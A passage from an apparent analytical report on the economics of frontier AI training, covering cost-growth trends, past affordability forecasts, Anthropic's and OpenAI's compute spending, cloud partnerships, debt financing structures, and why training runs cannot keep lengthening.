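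Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs raises the estimated growth in amortised cost from 2.4-fold to about threefold a year. The higher estimate avoids the uncertain TPU prices but rests on only 22 models. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate for the largest models that works out at 2.8-fold a year. A range of 2.4- to 3-fold a year probably summarises these studies fairly.

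### Why compute grew faster than its cost

If compute grew 4.8-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range for the largest models, and cost grew 2.4-fold, then FLOP per dollar doubled every year. But GPU price-performance improved only about 1.4-fold a year, according to the figure Cottier and colleagues used to depreciate chips. That leaves a further factor of about 1.45 a year to explain, which compounds to about 20 over eight years.

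Number formats could account for most of it. The 1.4-fold rate is for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and Cottier and colleagues note that the rate would be faster with shorter formats and the special circuits that chip makers added for them. They did not estimate how much faster, but Nvidia's specifications allow a rough estimate. The A100, the chip reportedly used for GPT-4, performs 19.5 × 10^12 ordinary 32-bit operations a second and 312 × 10^12 operations a second on 16-bit numbers in its specialised circuits. That is 16 times as many, or a factor of 1.41 a year when spread over eight years. This is an upper limit, because some developers were already using shorter formats early in the period.

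Utilisation probably contributed less. A doubling from 20% to 40% over the eight years would have added only about 9% a year. Longer runs did not contribute to this gap, because they raise compute and cost in the same proportion.

It is also possible that part of the gap does not exist. The compute trend and the cost trend come from different sets of models, and replacing one set with another can change a growth rate noticeably. Cottier and colleagues ran into this themselves. Amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year and training times grew 1.2-fold, so purchase costs should have grown 2.4 ÷ 1.2, or twofold. They measured 2.5-fold, and put the discrepancy down to the different models in each analysis. If cost really grew threefold a year, as it did without TPUs, FLOP per dollar grew by 1.6 rather than 2, and little is left to explain beyond ordinary hardware progress. (This assumes that compute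 for those 22 models grew at the general rate, which it may not have.)

Developers cannot repeat the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and the doublings that 8-bit and 4-bit formats offer are small compared with a factor of 16. Some evidence suggests that the extra improvement has already faded. Epoch AI estimated that the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million. The run used about 25 times GPT-4's compute for about 12 times the money, so a dollar bought about twice as much compute after 28 months. That is a 1.35-fold improvement a year, about the rate for the hardware alone. Two models are weak evidence, and both estimates could be well off. But if the rate has fallen to about this level, spending must grow more than threefold a year to keep compute growing at its past rate, compared with 2.4-fold in the past.

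### Forecasts from OpenAI's trend

People have been extrapolating these trends to implausibly large sums since at least 2018. In May of that year, OpenAI's post *AI and Compute* measured the compute used to train the most influential AI systems. Until 2012, it doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. From 2012 to 2018, it doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year, and rose 300,000-fold in total. OpenAI suggested that the trend might continue. The post measured compute in operations rather than dollars and did not specify how fast prices were falling.

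The trend did not continue. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest model in September 2026 would have taken about 6 × 10^32 FLOP to train. The estimate for Astra is less than 1/600,000 of that.

alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued on LessWrong that the trend had ended at almost the moment OpenAI described it. The post added estimates for large projects since 2018 to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling in the following three years, against about ten in the three years before. Returning to the trend line would have needed a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5–12 million and chips had not improved much since, so such a run would have cost $0.2–1.5 billion.

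The details were unreliable, as commenters noticed. Alexlyzhov calculated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game *StarCraft II*, took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier calculation on the forum had given 2.4 × 10^24, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. The two calculations differed mainly on whether DeepMind had trained 12 agents throughout or 600. Robi Rahman, who later worked on the 2024 cost study, commented that alexlyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards and that the true figure was 6 × 10^22, which makes the slowdown look worse.

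alexlyzhov was right that 3.4-month doubling was over. The pause was shorter than the post might have led readers to expect, though. In a comment below it, alexlyzhov passed on a remark by another writer, gwern, that disruptions to supply and demand were one cause of the slowdown and that it might be temporary. Two years later GPT-4 took around 65 times GPT-3's compute. By the owner's method it cost $40 million, a fifth of the lower end of alexlyzhov's range for a run only half as large again. Part of the saving came from newer chips. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, and the A100 is about two and a half times as fast on 16-bit numbers.

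The best-known affordability forecast came from Lohn and Musser (2022), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They kept the 3.4-month doubling, priced the compute, and asked when a single model would cost as much as the whole US economy produces in a year. They let GDP grow by 3% a year from its 2019 level and tried several price trends:

| Assumed trend in compute per dollar | Cost of one model passes US GDP |
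|---|---|
| No improvement | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

No plausible fall in chip prices can offset compute that grows 11.5-fold a year. Even if compute per dollar doubles every two years, cost still grows about eightfold a year. At the same growth rate, by December 2025 a single model would have needed every GPU in every data centre for three years. If the estimate of GPU supply was ten times too low, that point would have come only a year later.

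In June 2026, the most expensive run with a published estimate was still Grok 4's, at about one sixty-thousandth of US GDP. Lohn and Musser used the extrapolation to show that the trend had to break, not to predict that anyone would spend the whole of US GDP on a model, so it is unfair to count the GDP dates as a failed prediction. They suspected that the trend had already broken, since GPT-3 and the largest models of 2021 were below the trend line. They correctly expected growth to slow rather than stop.

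They seem to have underestimated how much compute would still grow. They wrote that future progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. Progress in algorithms has certainly mattered, but the compute used in the largest training run has also risen about 3,000-fold from GPT-3 to Astra.

Their estimates for specific model sizes were much better than the extrapolation. They calculated that a GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need 7,600 GPUs for a year and cost about $200 million. That comes to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice what Epoch AI later estimated for the real GPT-4, at a price per operation roughly in line with cloud rates. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the speed they assumed, and cost over $2 billion. Three years later,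 xAI used slightly more compute than that for Grok 4, at about a quarter of the estimated cost.

### Forecasts from slower growth

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, later made a version of the GDP calculation with slower growth, which moved the date when a training run would cost as much as US GDP to the mid-2030s. Simple assumptions give a similar date. If training compute doubles every six months and compute per dollar doubles every two years, cost doubles every eight months. GPT-4 cost about $40 million in March 2023, and that figure would have to double between 19 and 20 times to reach US GDP of around $30 trillion. This would take about 13 years, until 2036.

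The table makes the same calculation for the other growth rates in this section, with GDP held at $30 trillion.

| Growth in cost per year | Origin of the rate | One run costs 1% of US GDP | One run costs all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold | OpenAI's compute trend at constant prices | 2026 | 2028 |
| 3.1-fold | 2023 study, all systems | 2031 | 2035 |
| 2.8-fold | Cost doubling every eight months | 2031 | 2036 |
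| 2.4-fold | Cottier and colleagues, amortised cost | 2033 | 2038 |
| 1.6-fold | 2023 study, large-scale systems | 2042 | 2052 |

Nobody can yet check Heim's predicted date, and growth will presumably slow well before then. Still, training costs since 2023 have not fallen clearly below the trend behind his prediction.

Cottier's 2023 study estimated when a training run would cost $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. He took this threshold from Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecasts of transformative AI used a run of that size as a marker for how much the world might invest. Extrapolating from Minerva's $3.27 million at 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, he got 2032, with a 90% interval of 2031 to 2036. He did not believe this estimate, because Cotra and the Georgetown researchers had both argued that spending could not keep growing so fast, and because he suspected biases in his own cost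 estimates. For his best guess, he started at $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold, which gave 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062. He warned that these adjustments rested partly on intuition.

His starting cost has so far been more accurate than his growth rate. Grok 4's training cost of $490 million in 2025 was close to his estimate of $380 million and well within his interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. But costs have grown faster than his 1.6-fold a year. If they grow 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, a run will cost $233 billion in about 2032, the date he set aside as naive. The dates agree partly by luck, because the naive forecast started from too low a cost and then assumed faster growth.

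Cottier's projection from the large-scale trend alone was much too low. It put the cost of a large system at $80 million by the start of 2030, but Grok 4 cost about six times that amount more than four years before that date. Grok 4's cost was still within the projection's 90% interval of $6 million to $700 million.

### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues made a more modest forecast in 2024. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million, assumed growth of 2.4 times a year, and expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They extended the trend in cost itself, without assuming separate trends for compute and prices.

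Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected this sooner. Cottier and colleagues reported that he thought developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years. The published estimates do not show that any company did so. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that by July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's model database cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4, after adjusting for inflation. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is $400 million, which fits Grok 4. The database has cost figures for only some models, so there may have been more expensive runs that nobody has estimated the cost of.

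Epoch AI's median estimate of Grok 4's training cost was $490 million, above the roughly $310 million that growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4 implies for its release in July 2025. Epoch AI got the same median from a rental price per H100-hour as from the depreciation of purchased GPUs plus the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. In the 2024 study, cloud prices gave figures about twice as high as ownership did, so the agreement suggests that the gap between the methods had narrowed by 2025. A year after Grok 4's release, no run costing more had been added to the database, and the trend had risen to about $740 million.

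Astra probably returned costs to the trend, which implies $860 million for September 2026. At 40% utilisation, its estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 660 million H100-hours. The run would cost $1.3 billion at $2 an hour, roughly what OpenAI paid in 2025, or about $920 million at Grok 4's cost per operation. The billion-dollar run therefore seems to have arrived roughly on schedule, though the compute estimate, and therefore the cost, could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

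Cost estimates can remain uncertain even with better information about one input. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of an OpenAI training run at Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, it had satellite images to help judge the size of the site. It still had to allow for 90 to 165 days of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Those two ranges alone could make the highest cost almost four times the lowest.

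### What whole companies spend on compute

Total spending on compute is much larger than the cost of a single training run, and much better documented. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), an account of the company's filing for its stock market listing, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This covers everything the company does with its chips, including experiments and answering users. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, November 2026) puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year.

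| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026 | $9.9 billion in the third quarter | $50 billion planned for the year |

Anthropic's figure for 2025, a little over 40% of OpenAI's, comes from Epoch AI, which used reporting by The Information. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at about 80% of the rate OpenAI planned for the year. The $50 billion figure comes from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

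Computing power can grow faster or slower than spending, depending on prices. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so threefold growth in spending fits the usual 30% yearly gain in computing power per dollar. Some of the growth in Anthropic's spending came from higher prices. It bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing. If a company pays 30% more per chip-hour than a year earlier, quadrupling its spending buys only about three times as many hours.

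Spending on this scale has been affordable so far because revenue has grown too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. But in the most recent quarter compute costs grew faster than revenue, rising from 48% of revenue to 58%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute, but also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. It expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply.

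A model's final training run accounts for only a small share of these totals. If Astra cost about $1 billion, its final run took around 2% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Anthropic gave a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of its frontier models. A run of that size costs about $200 million at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, or roughly 2% of what the company spent on compute in one quarter. The totals are also growing faster than the cost of the largest runs. If a company's compute spending triples each year while the cost of its largest run grows 2.4-fold, the run's share of the total falls by a fifth each year.

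The industry's total spending now looks like a more pressing limit than the cost of a single run, which the forecasts in this section were about. Epoch AI expected the world's capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres) to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. The leading developers can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Once that is no longer possible, growing their compute fourfold a year would require the industry's capital expenditure to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the present US economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

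## How the money is raised: cloud credits, revenue and debt

OpenAI and Anthropic first paid for large-scale computing with money from the companies that sold it to them. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, and both developers agreed to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds. By 2026 those investments were small compared with the developers' spending. The money now comes mostly from customers, from new shareholders, and from lenders who expect revenue to keep growing.

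### Investors that were also suppliers

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered the five companies to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on what they handed over, lists the publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
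|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Amazon pays Anthropic for a stake in the company, and over the next few years much of the money returns to Amazon as cloud sales. The FTC's staff called this circular spending. Amazon keeps the stake, and its real outlay is the cost of providing the computing. Cloud companies also have some protection if the developer fails. One reasoned internally that it could sell the capacity to other customers or use it itself.

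At least one cloud company said publicly that separate teams had decided on the investment and the cloud contract, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

The developers also received discounts, some significantly larger than those the cloud companies advertised. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off certain GPUs for customers who committed for three years. The published report omits the partners' rates and doesn't divide the investments into cash and cloud credits, so outsiders can't tell how much of Microsoft's $13.75 billion OpenAI could spend as it liked.

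A cloud credit is a prepaid or donated allowance that the holder can spend only on one provider's computing services. An investment that the developer has promised to spend on the investor's cloud works in much the same way. Its value in dollars is a ceiling, and the price per chip-hour determines how much computing fits under it. At $2 an hour, $4 billion pays for 2 billion chip-hours, or about 46,000 chips running continuously for five years, which was the term of Anthropic's first commitment to Amazon. At the $5.97 that Amazon charged for prepaid H100 capacity in October 2026, the same sum pays for about 15,000 chips. The discount can matter more than the size of the credit. (A spending commitment is a floor as well, because the developer owes the money even if it no longer wants the capacity.)

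Moving to another provider is slow, even for a developer with money to spend elsewhere. At the time of the FTC study, Amazon and Google offered their AI chips only through their own clouds, and software written for one kind of chip has to be rewritten for another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

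A credit is also worth little if the provider has no chips to rent. In 2023 some developers waited months for AI servers. One cloud company wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed GPUs in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, which encouraged hoarding.

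The exclusive terms have since loosened. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, but OpenAI later trained Astra at the Stargate site in Texas, which is not a Microsoft data centre. The two companies renegotiated again in April 2026, and OpenAI has since received no share of the revenue from its models that Microsoft hosts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic now uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia and sells its models on the three biggest clouds, though Amazon remains its main provider, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*.

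The commitments grew as exclusivity weakened. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A year later, Anthropic had committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it left the capacity idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes these figures from the company's stock market filing. The cloud companies' investments can cover only a small part of these commitments.

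### Borrowing against a lease

Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings, and Anthropic borrowed almost none of it directly.

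Investors led by Apollo-managed funds, along with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of systems based on Google's TPUs. The borrower, AI XPV Platform, is a company that exists only for this transaction. It uses the loans to buy racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the investors from the lease payments. Keeping the racks, lease and debt in one company lets lenders see exactly which payments and equipment they have a claim on.

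The debt comes in three tranches, which are groups of loans with different rights:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google design and produce TPUs, profits when developers install more of them. It promises to cover losses on the A1 and A2 tranches, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion, but lends no money itself. Investors accepted an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower on A2 than on B, which saves about $660 million a year on $24 billion. Some of that difference arises because A2 is repaid before B, so Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to investors.

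Suppose an insurance company puts $100 million into the A2 tranche. AI XPV Platform draws the money to pay for a batch of racks when the batch is ready. This is one of about 16 such stages, spread over a little more than a year. Anthropic installs the racks, uses them to train models and serve customers, and makes its lease payments. If the special purpose company repaid the loan in five equal yearly instalments, the insurer would receive about $23.6 million a year, or $118 million in total. On the same repayment schedule, and with A1 paying about 5%, the full $34.5 billion requires lease payments of about $8.2 billion a year, which is about 12% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

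If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 investors. Broadcom makes up whatever they are still owed, within its limit, and the B investors receive only what is left after A1 and A2. With equal instalments, a default two years after the company had drawn all the money would leave about $19 billion owing on A1 and A2 and $3 billion on B. The outcome then depends on the price of used racks:

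| Racks sell for | A1 and A2 receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | $19 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| $18 billion | $18 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $9 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |

The $18 billion price comes from applying Cottier and colleagues' depreciation curve to two-year-old chips. The real price might well be lower, because Anthropic would be most likely to default after demand for AI had fallen, when other developers would also be selling chips.

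The financing for the buildings has a similar structure but involves different companies. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that everything except the computing hardware costs about $14 billion per gigawatt, so the site developers presumably supply the difference themselves.

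At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. This may explain why they demanded two percentage points more than the A2 investors.

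### Revenue and the bills it has to cover

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year and $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). These are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the share it receives.

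Forkast, citing documents that Bloomberg had seen, put OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $6.7 billion, against Anthropic's $11.5 billion. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to about $27 billion a year, so either the company grew very fast over the summer or its August run rate of over $40 billion was generously defined. OpenAI planned to spend about $12.5 billion a quarter on compute, nearly twice its second-quarter revenue, and investors were evidently paying for much of the difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* adds that OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models after business customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese ones.

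Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is an annual rate of $68 billion, only slightly above the $65 billion run rate the company had reportedly reached by the end of July, so growth probably slowed in August and September. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) attributed the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals', and expected growth to recover.

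Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, which run until 2045. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year from the end of September 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first year's bill is slightly larger than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the $451.6 billion includes that bill, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year, and revenue would have to rise by about 70% to match it, before Anthropic pays any staff. That would take less than five months at the third quarter's growth rate, or almost four years at 15% a year.

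Anthropic has a large reserve. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. Its stock market listing in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most of that money should have gone to Anthropic rather than to earlier shareholders, because the company itself was selling 97% of the shares on offer under the terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), set out two days before trading began.

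Some of the obligations are also less firm than the total suggests. Contracts worth $213.8 billion carry conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Either Anthropic or SpaceX, which now owns xAI, can cancel their agreement for xAI's data centres on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back during a shortage.

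Anthropic has to sign most of these contracts before it knows what it will earn. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that "really small movements" in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Over two years, revenue rises 6-fold if it grows 8% a month and 15-fold if it grows 12%. A company that buys computing for 12% growth but grows at 8% ends up with more than twice as much as it can pay for.

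### Whether investors will keep lending

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Investors arranged much of the debt in early 2026, when Anthropic, which has to repay it, had much less revenue than it does now. They supplied $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first in a programme meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers by the end of 2028. If the early loans perform well, more lenders should join and interest rates should fall.

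The record stock market listing, which came three months after Epoch AI's analysis, supports this conclusion. But the deals are evidence only about financing one or two gigawatts. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, chips for 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion. Guarantees on the same terms would expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion in total, though not all at once, because its exposure to each deal falls as the developer pays. Broadcom could hardly guarantee that much, so most of the later loans would need other guarantors or have to rely on the developers' own credit. Epoch AI's forecast therefore depends on revenue continuing to grow, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

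The companies that build most of the data centres are also running out of spare cash. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Between 2023 and early 2026, capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continue, capital expenditure will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or up to a quarter earlier or later depending on which years are used to fit the trends. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the five companies' combined capital expenditure had begun to exceed their cash flow by the second quarter.

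The date varies a lot between companies. Oracle had passed the crossing point by June 2026, and Amazon was about to reach it. If Epoch AI's trends continue, Alphabet and Meta will reach it in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% in the year to March 2026, but the cash left after capital expenditure fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

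All five companies are still profitable. They pay for a data centre at once, but its cost reduces their profits gradually over its working life. They can also borrow or sell shares, and Alphabet has already raised $85 billion from shareholders, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported. But they now need outsiders to agree. If both trends continued, outside investors would have to supply about 28% of capital expenditure a year after the crossing and 48% after two years. If outsiders supplied nothing, capital expenditure could grow only as fast as cash flow. With chips improving 30% a year, the amount of computing that the five companies buy each year would then grow about 1.6-fold.

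The guarantors' dependence on the borrowers is a more serious weakness. Google invests in Anthropic, competes with it, is one of its largest suppliers, and guarantees the rent on its data centres. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose money on its Anthropic shares and cloud contracts just as the data-centre lenders asked it to cover the missing rent. Broadcom would lose chip sales while it paid on its guarantee. Outsiders also find it hard to add up these risks. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the debt on Anthropic's leased chips from the filings of four other companies.

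*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article published by The Information, quotes executives at smaller cloud companies whose views are more mixed than the headline suggests. Charles Fisher, the finance chief of Lambda, said that lenders worry about how long GPUs last and how few customers there are, but he thought both worries were mistaken. He called the difficulty "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", since data centres take years to build and demand arrives much faster. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets would always finance contracts with customers that have strong (investment-grade) credit ratings. Nebius was able to borrow on the strength of Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any GPU capacity that Nebius couldn't sell.

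Robbins's condition also fits the Anthropic deals. Lenders have offered plenty of money when an established company guaranteed the payments, but less, and at higher rates, otherwise. Such guarantees are limited, and once they run out, the developers have to borrow against their own revenue.

### How far spending can rise

Nesov (2025) argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that the rapid growth in training compute relies on an increase in spending that can happen only once. A developer can go from spending a little on its largest training system to spending as much as the richest companies can afford. After that, spending can grow only as fast as those companies do, and compute grows with spending and better chips.

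His figures are for the purchase of a whole training system, including the buildings, and not for a single run. He estimated that the computing speed of the largest system was growing 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much speed each year. The cost was therefore rising faster than 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Cottier and colleagues measured for hardware purchases. He projected it forward from the Stargate site in Texas:

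| Year | Cost of the largest training system | Nesov's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion | Already built |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion | Under construction |
| 2028 | $140 billion | Borderline plausible |
| 2030 | $770 billion | Probably impossible without much more capable AI |

If spending then stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculated that systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. One commenter objected that systems would get cheaper in a slowdown because chip makers' profit margins would shrink. Nesov replied that removing the margins could cut the cost by at most 60%, which would shorten the 22 years from 2028 to 2050 by less than three. The same commenter estimated that compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year, by multiplying growth in chip production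 by improvements in the chips. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

The $140 billion system looks much more affordable now than it did when Nesov wrote. Anthropic alone had raised more than that by October 2026. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, $38 billion of up-front spending works out to $8.5 billion a year. At the same ratio, a $140 billion system costs about $31 billion a year, a little under half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company would also use the system to serve customers, not only to train models.

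Revenue has also grown faster so far than the cost of training systems, which Nesov's argument gives no reason to expect. A $4.5 billion system cost about 70% of the two developers' combined annual revenue at the start of 2025, while a $25 billion system cost about 24% in August 2026.

The $770 billion system is a harder test. It costs about $172 billion a year on the same basis, more than the whole of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in August 2026. The table assumes that one developer has half of their combined revenue in August 2030:

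| Combined revenue grows each year | Combined revenue in August 2030 | Yearly cost of a $770 billion system, as a share of one developer's half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | $300 billion | 115% |
| 1.5-fold | $530 billion | 65% |
| 2-fold | $1.7 trillion | 20% |
| 3-fold | $8.5 trillion | 4% |

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer could spend that share on one enormous system and use it for everything, its revenue would need to grow about 55% a year for four years. Mature technology companies grow 20–30% a year, according to You and Bye, who note that very few have doubled their revenue in a year after passing $1 billion. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic have beaten that standard every year since 2023.

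The result depends heavily on when revenue growth slows. If revenue doubles in the first year, grows 50% in the second, and then grows 25% a year, the system would cost about 70% of one developer's revenue in 2030, which is probably too much. If revenue instead triples in the first year, doubles in the second, and grows by 50% and then 25% over the next two years, the share falls to about 29%. You and Bye suggest that growth could follow the slower path if coding agents caused a single burst, as ChatGPT did in 2023, or the faster path if each new level of ability opens another market.

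Even a developer with enough revenue would need to borrow most of the $770 billion, which is slightly more than the five large companies expected to spend on data centres in 2026. It would also need suppliers that could provide enough chips and power.

Nesov's 1.4-fold annual growth is best read as the rate if spending stops rising. If developers' revenue grows 25% a year and they keep spending the same share of it, compute grows 1.75-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4), and the second 2,000-fold increase takes about 14 years instead of 22. Keeping up the 3.55-fold pace would require revenue to grow about 2.5-fold every year.

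## Limits of time and supply

A developer with the money for a larger training run still has to find enough chips, buildings and power, and then wait for the run to finish. Extra money shortens these delays only a little. One inexpensive way to increase compute has been to run the same chips for longer, but beyond some length, extending the run is no longer worthwhile, however much money the developer has.

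### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models that were each among the five largest by compute when they came out. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. That share may be too high for recent years, because 1.4-fold annual growth in training time accounts for only 21–24% of four- to fivefold annual growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

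Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explained why the lengthening has to stop. A developer who wants a model ready by a fixed date can start now with today's chips and methods, or wait for better ones and train for less time. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, so that a wait of t years multiplies what a dollar achieves per day of training by e^(gt). A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, when a dollar achieved less by a factor of e^(−gL). By the deadline, the run has achieved an amount proportional to:

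L·e^(−gL)

Starting slightly earlier makes the run longer but commits it to older chips and methods. If the extra time is d, the run grows by the fraction d/L, and everything in it gets worse by the fraction g × d. The extra time is worth having only while 1/L is larger than g, so the best length is:

L = 1/g

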